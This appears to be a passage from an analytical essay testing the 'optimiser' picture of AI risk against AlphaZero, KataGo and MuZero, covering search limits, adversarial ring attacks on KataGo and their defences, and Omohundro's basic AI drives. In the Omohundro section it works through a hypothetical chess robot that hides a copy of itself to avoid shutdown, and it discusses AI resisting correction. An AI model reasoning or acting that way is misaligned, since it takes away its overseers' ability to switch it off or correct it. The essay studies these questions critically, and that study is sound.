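Gwern is right about unlimited search. AlphaZero's selection formula never completely stops trying any legal move, so the search would eventually explore the whole game. But in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move, and each adds at most one position to the tree. If every chess position has about 30 legal moves, there are 30 × 30 = 900 positions after one move by each side, so 800 simulations can't visit every reply to every move. A full tree of games lasting 40 moves by each side would have about 30⁸⁰, or 10¹¹⁸, final positions.

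In the 2017 match, AlphaZero examined about 4.8 million positions per move, enough to cover every possible sequence of two moves by each side, but not three. It searches much further ahead along the lines it rates as promising, but until late in a game most of those lines stop before the game is over.

For most of the game, the search chooses between moves almost entirely on the basis of the network's estimates. If someone replaced the value network with one that counted captured pieces, the same 800-simulation search would mostly choose moves that led to captures. Turner's description fits this stage of the game better than Gwern's.

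Small games with known solutions make it possible to compare AlphaZero with a perfect player. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) makes this comparison in Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, the result of perfect play is known from every position. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces from a chocolate bar, and a mathematical rule identifies the winning moves. Standard AlphaZero played both games strongly but not perfectly, so even in games this simple its training and search did not reach the limit in Gwern's argument.

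As a chess game nears its end, more simulations reach finished games and return exact results. The program then aims more directly at the result, but only if the search visits the winning line. Suppose one move gives immediate checkmate but the network assigns it a probability of 0.1%, while another move has an average value of 0.5. With the constant of 1.25 from the worked example earlier, the unvisited checkmate scores 1.25 × 0.001 × √800 = 0.035 after 800 simulations. The search would need about 160,000 simulations for that score to pass 0.5 and for the checkmate to be tried.

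### Whether the network is only a cache

Gwern's claim that training corrects the network is stronger than his appeal to an unlimited search, because it applies to the actual program. If the network overvalued captured pieces, it would mispredict games in which a player sacrificed a piece and won, and gradient descent would reduce the error. Training therefore removes many of the substitutes for winning that Turner suggests.

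The search also gives the policy something better to imitate. The introduction to Eric Jang's Dwarkesh Podcast episode on building AlphaGo from scratch contrasts this with the simplest way of training language models by reinforcement learning. That method requires working out which of more than 100,000 pieces of text led to a right answer, whereas AlphaGo's search suggests a "strictly better" action at every move. "Strictly better" is too strong when the leaf estimates are wrong.

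AlphaZero's network differs from an ordinary cache, however, which returns answers that the full calculation has already produced. The network mostly judges positions that no search has examined, by generalising from others. Its errors can therefore follow a pattern, and training corrects them only in the kinds of positions that arise in self-play. An opponent who steers the game towards other positions can exploit the errors that remain.

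The estimate also differs from victory in the present game because AlphaZero trained on games between copies of itself, so the network predicts the result against an opponent that plays like AlphaZero. Setting a risky trap might be the quickest way to beat a weak player, but AlphaZero would avoid doing so if its copies usually spotted the trap.

### Giving up territory in order to win

Gwern also pointed out that programs using Monte Carlo tree search were known for giving up pieces or territory when they were ahead, if this made victory more certain, and for taking large risks when they were behind. He explained that the search passes back only wins and losses, not the size of a win.

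Suppose a Go program that is ahead must choose between two moves. The safe move wins by one point 99% of the time and otherwise loses by one. The ambitious move wins by 20 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 10. The ambitious move has an average margin of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17 points, against 0.98 for the safe move. If only the result counts, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the ambitious move is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the safe move 0.98. A program that plays the safe move isn't trying to maximise its margin.

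This is good evidence against one of Turner's suggestions, that the program might be pursuing captures or some similar sign of success. But it doesn't show that the program is aiming at the result rather than an estimate of it. A value network that has learned to predict wins will also rate the safe move higher, even if the search never reaches a finished game. Older programs used real results, because their playouts finished each game with fast, partly random moves, but AlphaZero has no playouts and relies on the network instead.

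### Why habitual moves improve a maximiser

AlphaGo's value network estimated the chance of winning, its playouts tested what a move might lead to, and its policy network had learned to predict the moves of human experts. One reader of the 2016 paper on AlphaGo was puzzled that the policy network helped so much. The reader had regarded AlphaGo as a demonstration of reasoning from consequences, and a program that compares outcomes would seem to have no use for a network that only proposes the usual moves.

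AlphaGo's developers had measured the effect by removing parts of the program and giving each version five seconds per move. The versions without the policy network guided their search with simple local patterns of stones.

| How the program judged positions | Elo with the policy network | Elo with simple patterns instead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network and playouts | 2890 | 2077 | 813 |
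| Playouts only | 2416 | 1457 | 959 |
| Value network only | 2177 | 1655 | 522 |

The policy network without search had a rating of 1517. Removing the policy network from the full program lowered its rating by 813 points, which gave it an expected score of about 1% against the complete version.

The simplest explanation for the policy network is that it saves time. An empty Go board has 361 possible moves. Ranking them with the value network would take 361 evaluations, one for the position after each move, while the policy network ranks them all in one. In one position shown in the AlphaGo paper, the policy network gave the move AlphaGo eventually chose a probability of 35%. Picking at random among 361 moves would give each a probability of 0.28%, so if that position were typical, the network would direct the search to the chosen move about 120 times as often as chance.

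The policy network helped least when the program relied on the value network alone, and most when the program had no value network. This favours the explanation about saving time over the reader's own favourite, which was that the value network makes mistakes a search can exploit. If the value network rates a lost position too highly, the search will choose moves that keep the loss hidden over moves that give a real chance of recovery. A network that suggests normal moves would keep the program away from such positions. But if that were the main reason the policy network helped, it should have helped most when the program relied on the value network alone. The comparison isn't decisive, because playouts also misjudge positions. In MuZero, errors in the value function evidently mattered more, since breadth-first search without a policy failed even with a perfect simulator.

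Others discussing the puzzle pointed out that the best move to investigate isn't always the one that looks best to play. A sacrifice that usually fails but occasionally wins the game is worth checking even if its estimated value is low. This explanation fits AlphaZero especially well, because its policy learns to predict how often the search visited each move. It fits AlphaGo less well, because AlphaGo's policy learned from experts' games, which show only the moves the experts played.

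One participant guessed that AlphaGo would be stronger without the policy network if it could search about 40 times as much. Another expected that the developers had tried this and found it did not work. Nobody in the discussion tested the guess, but if AlphaGo did need 40 times as much search to do without the policy network, that would still show how useful the network is.

A program with unlimited time could examine every consequence and ignore its habits, but one with five seconds needs them to select which consequences to examine. The usefulness of habits is therefore no evidence against reasoning from consequences. Habits do influence the final choice, however, because the search may never examine a move to which the policy assigns a very low probability, whatever that move would lead to.

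### What would have to change with the reward

If a system's objective is a separate part, as the optimiser picture usually assumes, someone could replace it without changing the rest. AlphaZero offers a way to test this. Suppose a team must win its last game of a chess tournament, so a draw is as bad as a loss. The engineers can change the score for a draw from 0 to −1 (and to +1 for the opponent) in a line or two of code, and leave the rules and the search procedure as they are.

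No adjustment can convert the value network's output to the new scoring, because the network combines the chances of winning, drawing and losing into one number. Suppose one position leads to a win 20% of the time and a draw 80%, while another leads to a win 60% of the time and a loss 40%. Under the old scoring, both are worth 0.2, and an accurate network gives 0.2 for both. Under the new scoring, the first is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while the second is still worth 0.2.

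If the network gave separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss, the engineers could change the value given to each outcome. Even then, those chances would apply to games in which neither player had to avoid a draw. The policy would also be a poor guide, because it learned from searches that favoured draws in difficult positions.

A larger change, such as giving +1 to the player who gets checkmated, would cause more trouble. Reversing the sign of the old estimates wouldn't work, because they predict games in which both players try to win, and games in which both try to lose would develop quite differently. The old policy might be worse than none, since it gives its highest probabilities to moves that avoid checkmate.

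| Part | What happens if the reward changes |
|---|---|
| Rules and search procedure in AlphaZero | Can stay |
| Score for finished games | People rewrite it |
| Value network | Needs retraining |
| Policy network | Needs retraining |
| MuZero's learned model | May need retraining, depending on what it left out |

Retraining could start from the old networks' weights instead of random ones. Parts of those networks presumably detect which pieces attack which squares, which matters however the game is scored.

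MuZero's case is harder because the old objective also determined what its model learned. Gwern illustrated the problem with a version of Othello in which the first player can press a button marked "win". A program trained to play this game perfectly would need to learn only to press the button, so it would have no knowledge of Othello to use if someone removed the button. Real games rarely allow such a shortcut, but Anand and colleagues' robot-arm experiments suggest a milder form of the same problem, because better models helped less once the reward function changed.

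To pursue a new objective, AlphaZero would need only a new score for finished games if its search were unlimited, as Gwern's argument implies. With 800 simulations, it would also need new value estimates and move probabilities, because it learned both under the old objective. If only the score changed, AlphaZero would play for the old objective in the opening and begin to pursue the new one as its search reached the end of the game.

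## How reliably the goal is pursued: strong Go programs beaten by weak ones

A system can pursue a goal well in familiar circumstances and still fail when an opponent interferes. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, rated these two abilities separately in a rough comparison of powerful optimisers. He was asking whether consequentialism (choosing actions by their consequences) has a simple core that excludes corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown by people). He considered AlphaZero a moderately strong argument that a simple core exists and includes search.

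### Kwa's comparison

Kwa counted a system as simple if its code takes up less than 10 kilobytes, or a few pages of text, and as coherent if it approximately maximises a utility function most of the time. Coherence under attack is more demanding, because the system must still achieve high utility when a somewhat weaker optimiser tries to disrupt it. Finally, he asked whether the system ranks plans using a model of the world.

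| System | Simple | Coherent | Coherent under attack | Searches a world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| AIXI-tl, a theoretical general agent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stockfish | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero and OpenAI Five | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Markets | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US government | Not applicable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evolution | Yes | No | No | No |

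Humans count as coherent only sometimes, because others can exploit their biases or indoctrinate them. Markets count as coherent because nobody can reliably exploit them, although only the individual participants plan. Evolution isn't coherent, since species often evolve to extinction. AlphaZero counts as coherent because it still wins when a chess opponent switches strategy.

If Kwa is right about AlphaZero, a few pages of code are enough to build a system that plans towards one goal and that nothing weaker can divert from it. In the real world, such a system would resist its makers' corrections as it would any other disturbance.

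Some entries are doubtful. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had no search program, so it is unclear why it gets a "yes" in the last column. Kwa marks AIXI-tl down because someone could switch it off, which is also true of AlphaZero. He evidently judged AlphaZero only within the game, where no legal move can switch it off.

The 10-kilobyte limit also excludes what AlphaZero learned. Its network weights take up about 110 megabytes at four bytes each, or 11,000 times the limit. The short program produces these weights through self-play, but the finished player includes them and so isn't simple. An attack on that player can exploit errors in what it learned.

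### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

One might expect self-play to remove such errors. Idealised versions of it provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and a program with an easily found weakness should lose games against itself until training corrects the weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns and chooses its moves in much the same way as AlphaZero.

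The researchers trained an attacking program in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. AlphaZero's search assumes the opponent would choose moves as AlphaZero does, whereas the attacker's search used KataGo's own policy network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could run that network on any position but could not access its weights. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones, and finally the strongest version with increasing amounts of search.

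The first attacker exploited the way games end. Go ends when both players pass, and the computer rules in these matches then score the board as it stands. The attacker left a few stones inside KataGo's territory. A human referee would have treated them as dead, but under these rules they stopped the territory from counting. KataGo passed anyway, and the attacker passed and won. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Passing was a mistake under the rules KataGo had trained on, and the researchers had switched off the options that make it follow human customs. When they added a rule against passing too early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

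A second attacker, trained against the version with the added rule, exploited a weakness that had nothing to do with passing. It also beat the original KataGo.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human when it uses more than about 128 simulations. The attacker used 600 simulations. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and about a million games compared with KataGo's 57 million.

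The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is a poor Go player. It loses to human amateurs, and its strategy did not work well against a very early version of KataGo. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other AlphaZero-style programs.

More direct evidence about AlphaZero comes from Finbarr Timbers and others, who, according to Wang and colleagues, trained a similar attacker against a replica of it. The attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used in training. Nobody has tested the replica against people, but Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays at least as well as a top-200 professional.

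### The encircled group

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The second attacker places a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would.

For most of such a game, KataGo's value network puts its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on how people can use the attack, describes KataGo playing elsewhere while the ring is in danger, often choosing the kind of slack moves AlphaGo made when far ahead.

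David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups shaped like a branching tree but fails for rings, presumably because a count around a ring can include the same liberties twice. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on a position containing a ring and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few parts of layer 26. Later training against the attack changed the same parts, so they are probably involved in the mistake.

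Other Go programs have the same weakness. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a discussion on a Go forum, Wu, writing as lightvector, recalled testing other programs when the problem with rings first came to light in about 2020 or 2021, and finding it in them too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player and one of the researchers, learned the attack from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat virtually any opponent. In 2026, by contrast, the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo reportedly won two of three games against KataGo after receiving a two-stone head start, apparently without using this kind of trick.

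### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the attacker could no longer beat KataGo at 32 simulations, winning none of 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games in which KataGo used 4,096 simulations.

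*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined two other defences and a longer run of this one, training new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
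| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, from a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A different kind of network | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason. It then needs to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the capture. As a result, one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves that are illegal under this rule. Training the attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

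For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier attacker but still lost often to the last one, which was trained with 26% as much compute as KataGo. Another attacker, which had not taken part in those rounds, was trained with only 5% as much. This attacker won 4% of games once KataGo used 4,096 simulations, so the defence helped against that attack. But the defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The undefended version beat the defended one in 66% of games at 4,096 simulations.

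The third defence changed the type of network, to test whether that was the source of the weakness. KataGo and similar programs used convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods first and might therefore misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With 32,768 simulations per move, it won two out of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which loses to amateurs and had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against the program when it used 512 simulations per move. Further training raised the attacker's win rate to 78%, even when the program used 65,536 simulations per move. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines both designs. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more resistant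 but still vulnerable.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, since a program that meets only copies of itself may never explore such positions. A commenter on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, their summary of the work, similarly argued that rings are rare in self-play, so the network learns them poorly. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine rounds of training included many games with rings, and the network learned to handle those rings without learning the general rule that a beginner can apply to any ring.

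When Tseng and colleagues published their work in conference proceedings in April 2025, they still concluded that none of the three defences withstood attackers that could adapt. They suggest that training against a much larger collection of attacks might work. Defending against a fixed attack takes little computation. Finding the attacks in the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

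### When the policy and the value disagree

In Go, nobody knows the true value of most positions. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained small versions of AlphaZero on games with known solutions: tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four. In tic-tac-toe they could check the network's estimate for every legal position.

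The program learned to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but its value network was badly wrong about some positions, mostly ones it had rarely or never visited in training. In some of these, the policy chose a winning move while the value network confidently predicted a loss. AlphaZero's loss function allows this because neither its policy term nor its value term penalises disagreement between the policy and the value prediction. The search can still choose good moves, which hides the problem.

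To find such positions in the larger games, Grupen and colleagues made the program play the move its search ranked lowest, across 100,000 games, and collected the endgame positions where the squared error of the value estimate was above 1. They found more than 10,000 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and more than 50,000 in Connect Four. Among these positions, which were selected for large errors, the average squared error was 2.63 in tic-tac-toe and 2.36 in Connect Four, where 4 would mean complete confidence in the wrong winner.

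They measured disagreement by turning the values of the positions one move ahead into a second policy,

π_v(a) = exp(v(a)) / Σ exp(v(b))

and calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the program's policy and this one. Here v(a) is the estimated value after move a, and the sum runs over all legal moves b. The average in the selected 4×4 positions was 1.41.

That number overstates the disagreement, because values between −1 and +1 cannot produce a very confident policy. Suppose one of ten moves wins and the other nine lose. A perfect network would put all its probability on the winning move, and the second policy would give it only 45%, so the measured divergence would be 0.80 even though the two don't contradict each other. The errors measured against known results are better evidence.

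Grupen and colleagues reduced these errors in two ways. They sometimes chose training moves according to the value network, and they added rotated, reflected or colour-swapped positions on which its estimates were inconsistent. The average squared error in the selected 4×4 positions fell from 2.63 to 1.20. They suggest that similar faults underlie KataGo's defeats, but their networks were tiny and they did not test this in Go.

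### How much the weakness matters

More search helps KataGo, and an unlimited search would find the refutation of every attack, but against the ring attack the improvement is slow. KataGo's win rate rose from 2.7% to 28% as its simulations increased from 4,096 to 10 million. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of about 460 points for nearly 2,500 times as much search, or roughly 40 points per doubling. In ordinary play between KataGo networks, Wang and colleagues estimate that an older version gains 834 points from a fifty-fold increase in search, or nearly 150 per doubling. The comparison is rough, since the result at 10 million simulations comes from only 50 games, but extra search seems to help much less against this attack than in normal play.

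A likely reason is that the search relies on the same faulty estimates. If the network rates the ring as safe in nearly every position the search reaches, averaging those estimates doesn't cancel the error. At 10 million simulations, each move also takes more than an hour on expensive home hardware.

People have blind spots too, as a participant in the forum discussion with lightvector pointed out. The contest was also unfair to KataGo in that the attacker practised against it for about a million games while KataGo could not learn from its defeats. No human has faced that. A professional who lost a ring of stones once would presumably watch for it in the next game.

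Tseng and colleagues use a standard that allows for human fallibility. A program fails it if an ordinary skilled human, taking over at certain moments, could consistently and deliberately get a much better result without hindsight. A program can have blind spots and still meet this standard, but KataGo fails because it has one that even a beginner can see. An amateur could take over and capture the group inside the ring.

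A flaw that appears only in positions that are rare in normal play can still matter, because an opponent who knows about the ring can aim for it in every game. It mostly doesn't matter to someone who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games, and KataGo was useful for years before anyone exploited the flaw. But the optimiser picture is partly about conflict between an AI and people who try to stop it, so average performance against opponents who aren't looking for weaknesses is the wrong measure.

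### The kind of coherence that remains

Kwa lists several meanings of coherence. If coherence only means maximising some utility function, KataGo's defeats are irrelevant to whether it is coherent, because Shah showed that any behaviour maximises some utility function.

Another meaning, which Kwa takes from Nate Soares, is that all of a system's actions are aimed at a single goal. The defeats are compatible with this. If a program estimated its chance of winning at 99% and the estimate was right, it would make sense for it to play safe moves elsewhere on the board. Training on Wu's practice positions led KataGo to save the rings it had previously lost, without changing the definition of winning, so the fault lay in its estimates of who was winning. Since KataGo's search mostly compares those estimates, one could also say that KataGo pursues a high estimate, and that the attacker finds positions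 where the estimate is high but KataGo goes on to lose.

Coherence can also mean that nobody can repeatedly take a system's money. Suppose KataGo bet on these games at its value network's mid-game odds, risking £99 to win £1. At 4,096 simulations, it would lose about £96 per game on average and would accept the same bet in the next game. Its preference for winning would be consistent throughout, so consistent preferences do not protect a system from these losses if its beliefs are predictably wrong.

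Coherence under attack is the sense of coherence that KataGo lacks. The attacking program reliably beats it, despite being a weaker player that used less computation in training and searches less. For Go, Kwa's table should say "sometimes" for programs of the AlphaZero type, as it does for humans. However, his own example was chess, which these studies did not test, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

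This weakens the argument that a system with a simple core will resist correction. AlphaZero shows that a short program can plan towards a goal, but whether its plans still work when something interferes with them depends on its learned estimates. Self-play left errors in those estimates that a much weaker player can exploit.

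## Why a game program does not reach beyond the game

A chess program cannot win if its computer is switched off. Omohundro predicted in 2008 that, unless its designers took special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. AlphaZero, KataGo and Stockfish play far better than people in ordinary games, and none of them has done any of these things.

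### Omohundro's chess robot

In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) called a system intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. He did not think it mattered whether the system used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by the robot's own standard. The robot would also protect its goal, since a later version that preferred checkers would play less chess. Omohundro doubted that barriers would help. If programmers stopped the robot from changing its own code, it would look for a way around the restriction, perhaps by building a second program to do the forbidden calculation.

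*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument to the claim that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, but that people in his audiences had shouted at him angrily.

Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it will win, and it expects to win 1,000 more if it stays on. It estimates a 10% chance that its owner will unplug it for good this morning, so its expected utility if it does nothing is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. Hiding a copy of itself on another computer would take as long as winning five games but reduce the risk to 1%, for an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000 − 5 = 985. The robot therefore hides the copy, although nobody programmed it to protect itself.

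AlphaZero lacks three things the robot needs to make this calculation: a model in which an owner can pull out a plug, the option of hiding a copy, and a utility function that counts games after the present one.

### A program whose world is the board

AlphaZero's search compares legal chess moves by the positions they lead to. Its search tree doesn't represent the computer being switched off, and no chess move could prevent that. More computing time only lets the search examine more chess positions. Its values also cover only the result of the current game, so it would gain nothing from an action that let it play more games tomorrow.

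Self-play is unlikely to teach the program about anything outside the game. If someone cut the power halfway through a training game, the game would have no result and presumably would never enter the training data, so the network would have no examples from which to learn to avoid power cuts. MuZero learns its own model, but the model's hidden state needs to keep only the information that helps predict rewards, values and moves. In MuZero's stored games, none of these depends on the power supply.

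*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, argues that a program's goals have meaning only within the search space for which people defined them. It concludes that a chess program cannot, by definition, step outside the game to reach its goal, however much computing power it has. This reasoning does not apply to programs with a wider search space, which the essay discusses next.

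The definition establishes that AlphaZero's search will select only chess moves. But the search still affects things outside the game, since any running program takes up memory and processor time that other programs could have used.

A listener in 2008 could reasonably have expected a superhuman chess program to show some sign of the drives Omohundro described. He told his audience that "even chess robots have the potential to be harmful", and claimed that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would develop these drives. His definition requires actions in the world, so he could reply that he never meant systems like AlphaZero, but that reply doesn't fit the way he used his chess example.

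A commenter under Shah's essay on coherence arguments complained that chess and Go programs had become superhuman and found plans no human had found, yet none had tried to shut down other programs on its computer to get more processing power. To the commenter, a theory that could not explain this did not sound very useful. One reply was that the programs might not have run for long enough. That can't be right for a program like Deep Blue, because running it longer only adds more chess positions to its search.

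The same commenter also gave a better reply, that it seems easy to build agents that don't know or care about anything outside what their designers have given them to reason about, although nobody understands this very well. Another participant doubted that the approach would work beyond games, because nobody knows how to specify even a machine that maximises the number of diamonds in the universe. The first commenter answered that chess, unlike the physical universe, is an imaginary universe whose contents a programmer can list completely.

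If this explanation is right, the good behaviour of game programs says little about which side is correct on advanced AI. Bayes' rule gives the effect of an observation on the odds between two theories:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | first theory) / P(observation | second theory)

The optimiser picture, properly stated, predicts resistance to shutdown only in systems with wide scope, and Drexler's view predicts none in a system built for a bounded task. Both therefore make it almost certain that a chess program will let people switch it off, so observing this hardly changes the odds between them. The observation does count against the cruder claim that great skill at any goal is enough to produce these drives.

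### Strategic awareness

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) names the missing condition. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, took the danger seriously. He put the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

His argument concerns systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, which means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives.

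Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero as agentic planners, but not thermostats or balls rolling downhill. His standard is fairly easy to meet, because a planner need not maximise expected utility, learn after its release or have any goal between tasks, and it can be a system that only answers questions.

The third property is strategic awareness. A planner has it if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Roughly, such a system could work out about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Carlsmith writes that AlphaGo does not meet this condition, because its models are limited to the Go board. By the same reasoning, AlphaZero does not meet it either, because its models are limited to its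 three games.

A system can act in the real world without having strategic awareness. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars probably plan, but that they lack this awareness because, as he understands them, they combine a simple route map with short-term predictions of traffic. A language model might represent a great deal about computers and governments, but it would be strategically aware only if it used that knowledge to choose its own actions.

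Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and a chess program with slightly more of it would not necessarily be dangerous. But AlphaZero's lack of it explains why getting stronger at chess brings the program no closer to Omohundro's robot, which resists being turned off. Like the 44 million games of chess AlphaZero trained on, another 44 million would contain no information about power switches.

### How a tree search might end other programs

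Although AlphaZero has no strategic awareness, its search might still take resources from other programs. In the discussion under Shah's essay, one participant claimed that a chess tree search would never hit upon shutting down the other programs running on its computer. Another called this unimaginative and described how AlphaZero could learn to do it.

A search tree can grow until it uses up the computer's memory. Many operating systems then end a program to free some, and not always the one that caused the shortage. The commenter had seen Linux end programs he wanted to keep while the one that had used up the memory kept running. If this happened during a chess game, AlphaZero could use the freed memory to build a larger tree, choose better moves and win more often. Training might then strengthen a tendency to search widely early in the game, until memory ran out, and to explore more aggressively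 afterwards.

| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The tree uses up the computer's memory | The programmer set no limit on the tree's size, or set one that does not work on that machine |
| The operating system ends a different program | The system's rules for choosing which program to end |
| The larger tree wins more games | Memory was limiting the search, rather than time or a fixed number of simulations |
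| Training strengthens the habit | The network influences how the tree grows, and winning reinforces that influence |

AlphaZero would never interact directly with the other programs or represent that they exist. The story has a precedent in a program that evolved to play tic-tac-toe on an expandable board. It learned to make the board so large that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

The AlphaZero that DeepMind described would probably not learn the habit. Its 800 simulations per move in training add at most 800 positions to the tree. If each position stores three four-byte numbers for each of 30 legal moves, the tree for one move needs at most 800 × 30 × 12 = 288,000 bytes. AlphaZero examined about 4.8 million positions per move in the 2017 match, for which the same calculation gives 1.7 gigabytes. That could cause a memory shortage on a small computer, but the network was no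 longer learning by then.

The last step in the table is also doubtful. AlphaZero's policy learns from the search's visit counts, not from the result of the game, so a habit of searching widely gets no direct credit for a win. The value network might come to rate complicated positions more highly if the program tended to win after reaching them. But if both sides in self-play ran on the same computer, the freed memory would help both, and neither would win more often. The commenter conceded that the benefit might be only noise in the training of AlphaZero's network, and suggested that the story would work better for related programs whose network directly controls how the tree grows.

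The participant who had complained about Omohundro's theory thought the story supported his view that words like "goal-directed" are leaky abstractions, simplified descriptions that leave out details that later turn out to matter. The danger in the story comes from how one program and one operating system manage memory. A theorem about utility maximisers would give a programmer no reason to think of this danger, and a programmer who did think of it could limit the tree's size without the theorem. Even a proof that the program's code was correct would not cover a fault in the operating system. He argued that an hour spent reading the source code was worth five hours of philosophy, and that safety researchers might do the most good by writing a checklist for whoever builds the first general AI.

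Another participant agreed that Shah's argument rested on leaky abstractions but doubted that anyone had much better ones. The participant also worried that readers would conclude that powerful systems are safe if they don't look like the ones people expect to be dangerous. The checklist has a related weakness, because someone must think of each item before it goes wrong. Omohundro's argument can at least guide the search toward anything that would improve the score and isn't prevented.

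However, a limit on memory would end the problem in this story. AlphaZero never represented getting memory as useful, so it would not look for a way around the limit, whereas Omohundro's robot would. A program can therefore take resources without planning to, but people can then repair it like ordinary faulty software, without it resisting.

### Whether a chess program wants to win

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, defines a system as wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever its internal workings. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably begin to talk about its goals.

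In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares responded to people who thought language models had refuted the optimiser picture because they wanted very little. The models of the time were also poor at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and he claimed that this weakness and the lack of wanting were more or less the same fact. The world is too large and surprising for anyone to plan such a task fully in advance, so a system that finishes one has to keep returning to its target after each setback. He thought it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for AI to start succeeding at these tasks without also showing more signs of wanting.

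Soares acknowledged that chess programs were already a partial exception to his description of AI. A program that wins however its opponent plays is steering the board towards checkmate, and he counted this as a limited kind of wanting.

A commenter turned this example into a dilemma. If someone overturns the board, swaps the pieces or refuses to carry out the program's moves, the program does nothing to stop them. It does not register that a game is taking place in the real world. Either the program wants to win anyway, in which case wanting implies nothing about how a system will behave in the real world, or it doesn't, in which case a system can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

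Someone on Soares's side answered that a chess program does want to win within the space it operates in, but its training limits what it can know and learn to value. The commenter on *Contra strong coherence* who described AlphaZero as reliably winning at Go without getting distracted similarly thought that the drives Omohundro predicted follow only once an agent has a lot of information about the world and can do things like run commands on a computer.

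This answer resolves the dilemma by defining wanting relative to a set of obstacles. AlphaZero can overcome almost any move a human opponent makes, but it cannot counter someone interfering with the board itself. Soares's claim then becomes that a system that is good at a task will persist against the obstacles in that task, which is plausible and close to true by definition. For a long engineering project, those obstacles might include late deliveries, failed tests and uncooperative officials. Neither chess programs nor the definition of wanting can establish the further claim that a system trained to overcome these obstacles would also treat its own shutdown as one.

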